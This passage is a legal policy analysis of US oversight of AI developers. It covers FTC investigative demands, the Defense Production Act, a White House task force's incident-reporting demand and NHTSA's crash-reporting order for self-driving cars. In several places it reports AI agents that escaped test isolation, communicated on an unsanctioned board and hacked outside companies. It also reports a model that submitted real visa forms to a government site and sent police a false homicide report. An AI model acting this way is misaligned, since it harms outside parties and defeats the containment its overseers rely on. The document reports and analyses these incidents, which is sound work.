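A demand can also lead to an order that changes a company's conduct. If the FTC finds a violation, it often settles the case with a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and could require a safety programme with outside audits. Curi reported that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of significant costs and changes to the design of its models that could result from the investigation. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that FTC investigations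 can end in civil penalties. The agency usually cannot obtain these for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can seek them if the company later breaks a consent order.

The senior official described the investigation as "industry-wide", which could cause a procedural problem. If the FTC sends the same questions to ten or more developers and evaluators, a recipient could argue that the agency needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

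### The case that a safety failure is unfair or deceptive

The FTC has no statute on AI safety, so it has to bring the incidents under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts and practices in commerce. Under the policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

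This would explain why the FTC asked for marketing materials along with incident records. If a developer advertises that it tests its models in secure isolation, but its logs show repeated escapes, the FTC could argue that customers paid for a level of care they did not get. Publishing detailed safety commitments gives the agency more statements to check.

A practice can be unfair even if the company never made a claim about it. Since 1994 the Act has required the FTC to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The closest precedents concern data security. *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015) arose after hackers broke into a hotel group's computers three times and stole customers' payment details. Wyndham argued that it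 was a victim of crime, but a federal appeals court let the FTC's case proceed because a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if someone else causes it more directly.

Ferguson has gone further and argued that AI agents are not really "somebody else". He suggested in September that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack. Infobae reported that he also told Reuters that, according to logs, the systems had followed their instructions. That fits poorly with METR's finding that the agents communicated on an unsanctioned board, and with OpenAI's account, summarised in Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, that models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. The FTC may not need to settle the disagreement, because *Wyndham* suggests that a developer's failure to contain its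 agents could be enough for liability, even if it did not tell them to attack.

The FTC might find it harder to write a remedy. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to test AI models with reasonable care would have the same defect. The FTC would have to define adequate isolation, and it would need technical information from the developers to do that.

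### Models that nobody could buy

The theory is weakest when the harm came from an unreleased model, because no consumer bought that model in reliance on a false claim about it. The FTC would have to argue that general claims about a company's safety practices helped sell its other products, and that customers of those products would have cared about what happened in internal tests. Some business customers plainly would have cared, but it is less obvious that someone who uses a chatbot to write emails chose it because of the developer's test procedures.

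An unfairness claim has a similar gap, because the injury must fall on consumers and the direct victim of the July attack was a company. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers. It could also point to Hugging Face users, if the attack exposed their data or cut off a service they relied on, but it would have to prove that their injury was substantial. It could more easily show that they could not have avoided the injury, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the test was running.

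Developers would also say that cyber evaluations benefit the public by revealing dangerous abilities before release, but the FTC would challenge only testing without adequate isolation, and developers can keep nearly all the benefits of a test while running it in a secure environment. Walker reported that a public-interest law group has already sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging an unfair business practice. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act itself, so that suit has to rest on other law, but it may give an early indication of how judges respond to the argument.

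Anthropic's position is somewhat different because one of the models in its incidents, Mythos 5, had customers. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the model for all customers in June to comply with export restrictions, and restored it after the government lifted them. The FTC could ask what Anthropic knew about the model's behaviour while selling access, and whether it left out anything a buyer would have wanted to know.

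These weaknesses would matter in a lawsuit, but they are unlikely to defeat the demands. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts Co.* (2001), sellers of investment courses resisted civil investigative demands, arguing that other federal laws placed their business outside the FTC's jurisdiction. The D.C. Circuit enforced the demands because a court will normally refuse only if the agency clearly lacks jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products to millions of people, so neither could easily show that. The FTC can therefore obtain records about an unreleased model under a legal theory that might later fail in court.

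### Demands in retaliation for speech

The First Amendment gives companies a stronger objection. An official may not use an otherwise lawful power to punish someone for protected speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech caused the response.

Media Matters, a liberal media-monitoring group, used this argument against the FTC in 2025. The group had reported in 2023 that the social network X was placing advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and large advertisers left the site. In May 2025 the FTC, chaired by Ferguson, sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand. It said it was investigating possible collusion in advertising boycotts. In August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., blocked the demand with a preliminary injunction,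 a temporary order based on who is likely to win. She thought the FTC had probably acted in retaliation, and cited Ferguson's earlier comments about groups that fight disinformation, hostile remarks by people he had hired, and the demand's sweeping scope. In October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the injunction during the FTC's appeal.

The FTC had also argued that Media Matters sued too early, because a civil investigative demand has no force until a court orders compliance. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin* raised a related question about state subpoenas. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded records, including donors' identities, from a group of pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. Lower federal courts told the group to bring its constitutional objections in state court first, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to hear the case. The dispute was about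 when a federal court may consider such objections, not whether New Jersey's motives were improper. Timing also matters to AI developers, because a demand can frighten investors and customers long before a judge enforces it.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw, in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation came after Anthropic refused to allow certain offensive uses of its tools, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The prospectus also warned that the company's public positions on AI safety could expose it to investigations and selective enforcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and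 Ferguson has accused AI firms of frightening the public to win regulation that would form a "moat" against smaller competitors. Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning of disproportionate scrutiny.

Even so, Anthropic would have a harder case than Media Matters. Its models broke into three organisations. A consumer protection agency has an obvious reason to ask about that, whatever its chairman thinks of Amodei's opinions. OpenAI also received a document demand on the same day. The "moat" remark is ambiguous too, since an official may criticise a company's lobbying and still investigate its conduct in good faith.

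Anthropic could strengthen its argument by showing that the FTC treated similar companies differently. Meta has disclosed that one of its models also hacked another company during testing, which it blamed on a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test. As of 26 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only AI companies known to have received document demands, but the FTC has said that more will follow, and it has not named the other companies whose people must testify. Questions about Anthropic's policy positions or its contacts with campaigners would have little to do with the incidents, so they would be better evidence of retaliation than the choice of recipients.

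### Companies that report on themselves

Another objection is that the demands punish companies for being honest. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, and it published what it found. If the result is a 50-page subpoena and testimony by its executives, another developer might review fewer runs or avoid putting the results in writing. Regulators would then learn less, and so would other developers that could have avoided the same mistake.

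A demand for information is not formally a penalty, but it still gives companies a reason not to disclose incidents, because answering the demand takes lawyers and engineers months and the answers can support a lawsuit. The objection assumes, however, that disclosure caused the investigation. If the New York Post's account is right, the FTC was already investigating when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Hugging Face had also announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so OpenAI's silence would not have kept the attack secret.

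The companies have also not always disclosed incidents promptly. Anthropic disclosed only in October that in July one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. Some incidents may still be unknown to the public, since Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential ones. If a regulator did not ask about anything a company had announced, companies could shield themselves from questions with a short press release, and the regulator would have to leave out the incidents it had most reason to examine.

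The objection is more persuasive when applied to how the FTC uses the answers. American aviation regulators have long waived penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots and others report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Legislators can also make reporting compulsory, so that a company that keeps quiet gains nothing and risks a separate violation. The FTC cannot create such a duty with a civil investigative demand, but it chooses which cases to bring and could announce that it will treat a developer more leniently if the developer finds an incident itself, reports it quickly and keeps the records.

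## White House demands on AI developers, with and without a statute

On 9 October 2026, five days before the FTC sent its document demands, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose any incident involving their models immediately. Its leaders, who include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, said this was "not optional" but did not name a law that required it. In 2023, President Biden had ordered developers to submit safety reports, citing the Defense Production Act of 1950, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

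### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president direct industry towards military needs, for example by making companies fill defence orders first. To do that, the government has to know what industry can produce. Section 705 therefore authorizes the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The words "or otherwise" are broad enough to cover a letter or a questionnaire.

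The information must serve the Act's purposes. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, by Bullock (2024) of the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the passage that lets the president seek what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or administration" of the Act. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before an inquiry starts, an official must define its scope and purpose, and the government must confirm that no agency already holds adequate data. A developer that had voluntarily given its test results to one agency could cite that last condition if another agency demanded them.

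Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously. Section 705 also bars officials from publishing information that a company asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

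### Executive Order 14110 and the first reports

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general models capable enough to threaten national security, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Until Commerce set a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, used about a fifth of that by outside estimates. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

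Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too.

Commerce began on time, and by the end of January 2024 developers were handing over "vital information", including safety test results, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Bullock describes this first round as a one-off survey of selected companies. Industry groups complained that a government review would slow innovation, although companies only had to report and did not need permission to release their models. A Commerce spokesperson would not say which companies had to comply, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the government learned.

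### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that controls exports and surveys defence industries, proposed a rule to make the reports regular. It would have required any American company to notify BIS every quarter if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months. The rule would also have covered companies that planned to build or acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits a second.

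The notice would have been short. BIS would then have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. BIS would have had to ask about red-team results and the security of model weights, but it could also have asked about anything else relevant, because the proposal stated that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The rule would therefore have set who had to answer and how fast, but let BIS choose the questions. If this system had existed in July 2026, BIS could probably have asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and received answers by the end of August.

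BIS expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds, and estimated that the work would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is some 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate looks low for companies that would have to explain complicated safety tests, but even several times as many hours would cost little compared with training the model.

The rule would have required companies planning a large training run to identify themselves. BIS could not have relied on questionnaires alone, because it could not know which companies to send them to. For companies it could identify, Section 705 seemed to make a rule unnecessary. Commerce had already obtained reports by questionnaire, and in the Line of Business case the D.C. Circuit had let the FTC order reports from hundreds of manufacturers without notice and comment.

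The duty also covered future plans and had no end date, so it looked much more like a regulation than the FTC's questions about past years did. Regulations under the Defense Production Act are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, but the Act requires a similar one with at least 30 days for comment, and BIS allowed 30. A published threshold would also have helped in a prosecution, since section 705 punishes only wilful refusals and a company could hardly claim ignorance of a duty that applied to everyone above the threshold.

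According to Bullock, officials had used section 705 mainly for one-off assessments of particular industries, including artificial intelligence in 1994. Nobody had used it to collect information from an industry indefinitely. This gave BIS another reason to be careful, since a record of public comment helps an agency defend a new practice if it is challenged.

### Whether AI safety counts as national defence

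People expected a challenge on the ground that Biden had used a law about military supply to regulate civilian software. Several prominent Republican officials took this view. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment on the proposal that the Act is an emergency statute, which the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defence production.

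After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush remarked that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using the section on AI companies would bring "challenge and controversy", though he also thought the section was clearly written and gave strong authority.

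Bullock considers the critics' policy argument reasonable but their legal argument weak. Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking takeovers that would have given Chinese companies stakes in American chip makers. Nothing in the Act requires a survey under section 705 to end.

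Those examples are a better reply to the objection about emergencies than to the one about purpose. In both, the president directed supply or ownership, whereas section 705 covers only information that helps the government administer the Act. BIS had to show why safety reports would do that. It argued that the armed forces might soon depend on these models in military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know whether to stimulate their development and whether they worked safely and reliably.

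This is convincing for questions about computing clusters, stolen weights or a model's skill at hacking. It would be much less convincing if BIS had asked whether a chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, which its open-ended list of topics might have allowed. Judges would have decided the limits without deferring to BIS's reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court ended such deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, but the phrase "in his discretion" would still have favoured the government.

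No court had to decide, because the companies with the best standing to sue did not object to compulsory reporting. Anthropic asked BIS for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted standardised questions confined to national security and a limit on how the government could use the information. Bullock concluded in October 2024 that a lawsuit was unlikely and that the reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped them.

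### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and the proposal does not appear to have gone any further.

Section 705 did not depend on Biden's order, so a president could demand reports from AI developers again without asking Congress for new powers, provided the Defense Production Act is in force. Congress renews most of the Act for a few years at a time, and the renewal that covered Biden's order ran until 30 September 2025. But section 705 allows the president to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would extend the power to the end of September 2027 even without a later renewal. A company might object that the Act's expiry clause ends section 705 along with most of the title that contains it, and it is uncertain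 whether that argument would succeed.

In early 2026 the Trump administration's Defense Department threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's restrictions, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. The threat involved the Act's power over supply, which is far more intrusive than its power to obtain information.

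### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. A president can set up such a group without Congress, but he can't give it the power to compel answers unless he has that power himself.

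The Force had its first case within days. During a test, one of Anthropic's models had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

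The Force's leaders responded the next day with a statement, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then act swiftly to remedy all harm. They called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", and said they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI firms.

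The demand is broader than an information-only request because the leaders also told companies to repair the damage, cooperate with law enforcement and add safeguards to prevent the failure from recurring. The duty to notify is in effect a standing order to the whole industry, but it is vague. The leaders did not define "incident", which could mean a break-in at another company, a false tip to the police or a user tricking a chatbot into swearing. They specified no penalty and no deadline except "immediately".

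The leaders claimed authority from the federal government's responsibility to protect its systems and the public, and from a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers. They named no statute, regulation or executive order. Since an agency needs legal authority to require a report, a company could ask which law authorised this one. A standard incident form for the whole industry would probably also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

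### The voluntary accord behind it

The memorandum is presumably the one-page accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed at the White House in late September. They committed their companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, checks by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies would also try to ensure that their AI tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The standards are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

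Even apart from that, the accord is a poor basis for the October demand, because none of its reported terms commits companies to tell the government about incidents, and the Force addressed its demand to all AI companies, including those that had signed nothing. The administration had also passed up an earlier chance to address incident reporting. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. The White House kept the plan secret, and the companies it had consulted were relying mostly on memory for its contents.

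The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its recommendations to the president are therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, it agreed to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Michael took charge of the reporting system. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

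Clayton's remarks cast doubt on whether companies already had a duty to report. MeriTalk (2026) reported that on 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. If the Force was still considering them, it had probably not imposed any eight days earlier.

In early November Michael promised to publish, within a week or two, all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs. That list would be an obvious place to name the authority for compulsory notification. But The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he also warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry". He seemed keen to keep Congress out of the matter, though only Congress could remove all doubt about the Force's authority.

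By the Force's meeting on 12 November, the emphasis had moved from threats towards incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and that members discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Accounts differ on who would get liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, described a recommendation that agencies limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for companies whose defences AI attackers had overwhelmed. Geller's version fits better with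 the discussion of infrastructure operators. If it is right, a bank may get some protection for reporting an attack, but the developer whose model carried out the attack would get none.

On 3 December the Force and the six signatories set some dates for carrying out the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House announced no date for an incident reporting system.

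### Why companies comply anyway

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved before the Force's statement appeared, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Its disclosure therefore does not show that the demand works. The company may have had the new accord or the newly created Force in mind, but it also had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, because the government websites had received the forms and the Philadelphia police announced the false homicide tip themselves.

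An executive who withholds an incident from the Force may later have to explain why under oath, because the people asking also hold other offices. The Force cannot issue subpoenas, but Ferguson's FTC can, and it did so within days of the statement. The Force has also planned a committee to coordinate with the FTC and the Justice Department. The Justice Department has set up its own AI task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

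The administration has also shown that it can interfere with the companies' products. In June it forced Anthropic to disable a new model on security grounds, which Sy and Hudgins called unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The same month Trump asked developers to give the government early access to models for testing, though this was formally voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argued that a programme called Gold Eagle made this request close to a licence, if companies could not release their best models until officials had approved the list of partners receiving them. OpenAI negotiated with the government before it released GPT-5.6 widely, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A company that expects to negotiate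 its next release with the White House has good reason to answer its questions.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of licensing restrictions and immigration measures against staff, as well as selective investigations. Companies list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has planned these measures. But other developers will have noticed that the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

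Pressure of this kind works best on companies that need something from the government, such as a contract, an export permission or a smooth release. It would have little effect on a small developer with no federal business, or on a foreign company that publishes its models' weights. The government also can't be sure that an answer is complete. Developers can decide for themselves what counts as an incident, and there is no specific penalty for leaving one out, although deliberately lying to federal officials can be a crime under general law.

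Companies also lose protections when officials name no statute. Under Biden's proposal, they would have had a numerical threshold, fixed deadlines and a chance to comment. Officials who leaked their answers would have faced criminal penalties, and a company could have challenged the final rule in court. The Force's statement offers none of these, and a judge might decide that a company had nothing to challenge until the government punished it for not complying.

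Trump could turn at least part of the demand into a legal duty by invoking section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if the power is still in force. Hacks of critical infrastructure would fall within the Act's broad definition of national defence, but 20 incomplete visa applications would be hard to fit within it. He would have to rely on the same reading of the Act that many Republicans condemned as overreach when Biden used it.

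## The US order to report crashes of self-driving cars

The Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report every incident immediately but cited no law that required them to. Companies that make or run self-driving cars in the United States have had a similar duty since June 2021, but theirs is based on a statute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, imposed it through a standing order that it has since amended three times.

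### The power and the companies

The Safety Act, the main federal law on vehicle safety, lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports" or answer specific questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act has almost the same wording. In *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), NHTSA said it would use the reports to check whether specific manufacturers were keeping their vehicles free of dangerous defects and recalling those that had them, as the Safety Act already required.

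The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must pay attention throughout.

NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers and robotics, electronics, AI, ride-hailing and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order binds only companies that NHTSA names and serves, so the agency has to add new firms as they enter the market. Companies must report crashes of prototypes on roads open to the public, but not crashes on private test tracks.

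NHTSA had used a standing order before. In 2015, while investigating the risk of rupture in air-bag inflators made by Takata and another supplier, it told vehicle manufacturers to report ruptures within five business days.

### What triggers a report

A crash is any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car can also be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for instance if it brakes suddenly and allegedly makes two other vehicles collide. A crash must be reported only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash.

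The deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which NHTSA defined as information from any source and in any form, even if nobody has verified it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members make about 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the country, feared that a production-line worker who read a news story at lunch could put the company on notice. NHTSA refused to narrow the definition because it had often first learned of crashes from news reports, but it said it would consider leniency if the employee had nothing to do with safety (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2021).

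The first amendment, in August 2021, moved reporting to a web portal and changed little else. The two later amendments changed which crashes companies must report and how quickly.

| Event | Original order, June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | One day, with an update at ten days | One day, with an update at ten days | Five days; a pedestrian or cyclist must have been struck |
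| None of these, but an air bag deployed or a vehicle needed towing | One day, with an update at ten days | Five days | Five days; towing counts only for automated driving systems |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly, however slight the damage | Monthly, however slight the damage | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
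| Nothing to report that month | Monthly confirmation | Monthly confirmation | No report |

The Alliance had asked for a single five-day deadline in 2021. NHTSA agreed to this for crashes that involved only an air bag or a tow, which it expected to be 92 percent of the urgent reports. It kept the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes because it might want to send investigators before evidence disappeared. The change took effect about 17 months later (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

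NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) dropped the one-day deadline and let one company report a crash on behalf of the others whose equipment was in the car. According to Sedgwick (2025), the amendment was part of a wider plan to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles. The changes reduce the burden on companies, but NHTSA's earlier point about evidence still applies, and companies now have five days to report even fatal crashes.

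A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue the company to compel it to answer.

### Whether the order is really a rule

NHTSA issued the order without publishing a draft or taking comments. Its existing early-warning regulations applied only to manufacturers and required no information specific to automated driving, and the information they did require often reached NHTSA many months after a crash. A new regulation would have taken much longer than an order. NHTSA also wrote the document as an investigative order, which it served on named companies to find out whether they were obeying the law. The Administrative Procedure Act requires statutory authority for such an order, but not public comment.

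The order was arguably a rule in all but name. It applies to nearly a whole industry and covers future crashes. The original version ran for three years, and NHTSA has since extended the reporting duty to April 2028. NHTSA weighed safety against cost, much as a rule-maker would, when it chose a $1,000 damage threshold and decided that towing matters for one technology and not the other. It also said it expected companies to set up internal reporting processes and train their staff.

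Congress arguably pointed NHTSA towards rule-making too. After a scandal over Firestone tyres, it told the agency to establish early-warning reports by regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the crash order as "an early-warning mechanism", and a company challenging the order would certainly quote that phrase to argue that NHTSA should have issued a regulation instead.

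NHTSA's best reply is that the statute lets it require reports by "general order", a power that would be of little use if every order to many companies had to go through notice and comment. The D.C. Circuit treated the FTC's orders to hundreds of manufacturers as investigation for similar reasons. But those orders required information about past years, while NHTSA's applies to future crashes.

The order does not tell companies how to build or test their cars. It also does not require them to look for crashes they have not heard about, although NHTSA expects them to investigate safety incidents with reasonable diligence. These limits probably make the order defensible, but the argument weakens each time the agency extends the order, because an investigation that lasts seven years and covers every company in the field is hard to distinguish from permanent regulation.

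No company appears to have asked a court to decide the question. The Alliance's 2021 comments focused on the order's breadth, duplicate reports and the work involved. The Alliance estimated that a one-day report took about eight hours of staff time, four times NHTSA's estimate. Companies that depend on NHTSA for exemptions and recall decisions may also have seen little point in suing over a form they could persuade the agency to shorten.

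Companies could comment on the order because it still needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. NHTSA applied for emergency approval on the day it issued the order, and the White House budget office granted six months the next day. To extend the order beyond that, NHTSA had to take public comment, and some of the 2023 and 2025 changes resemble what industry groups asked for in that process. Clearance therefore gave companies some of the input they would have had through notice and comment, but only after the reporting duty had begun.

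The budget office approved the collection for another three years in March 2023. An agency that relies on a standing order has to keep renewing this approval as well as the order. NHTSA still called the approval current in a March 2026 notice, but by May it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. If so, a company that failed to report during the gap could argue that the Paperwork Reduction Act protected it from a penalty.

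NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would end the argument over procedure. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, written when the one-day deadline still applied, predicted a proposal that November, possibly with a duty to report fleet sizes and miles driven. NHTSA was still planning the proposal in May 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists proposals on tyres and lighting that the agency announced in the autumn, but none on crash reports.

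### What the reports have produced

NHTSA initially expected about 3,400 Level 2 crash reports a year. Its first public release, in June 2022, contained 392 from roughly ten months, along with 130 crashes of automated driving systems. NHTSA now estimates 3,704 initial reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,425 for automated driving systems, at about two hours of work each.

The reports don't show which system is safest, because companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has a better record than one with 10 crashes in 100,000 miles, but the order's data would include only the crash counts. NHTSA says it did not design the programme for such comparisons and can ask for mileage when it investigates.

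Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they detect. NHTSA warns that many Level 2 cars record little about a crash or cannot transmit the data, so the manufacturer may not know about the crash unless the owner calls. Tesla's cars transmit unusually detailed data, and Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 Level 2 reports, but it still misses many crashes. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an air bag or seat-belt tensioner had fired, and that air bags deployed in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to police.

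Some reports are wrong or incomplete. Companies have labelled driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, according to NHTSA's data page, and the agency has been working with them on corrections. NHTSA publishes most of each report, since police records often contain the same facts. But companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written narrative. An outsider would learn the most about why the system failed from these three items. Tesla has routinely withheld its narratives.

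In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of crash reports, saying it would delay them. The agency instead checks the reports against police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports that the company had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

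Despite these faults, the reports have helped NHTSA decide what to investigate. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports under the order described crashes in fog, sun glare or similar conditions while the company's "Full Self-Driving" system was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports were too few to show how often the system failed, but they were enough to justify asking Tesla for more information.

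The order's role in the better-known Autopilot recall is less clear. NHTSA opened the investigation that led to the recall in August 2021, weeks after the order took effect, because of 11 crashes at emergency scenes, most of which happened before the order. Crash reports added to the evidence over the next two years, but the agency also analysed vehicle data and questioned Tesla. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars to strengthen the software's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. A few months later NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had worked.

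### Cruise's incomplete reports

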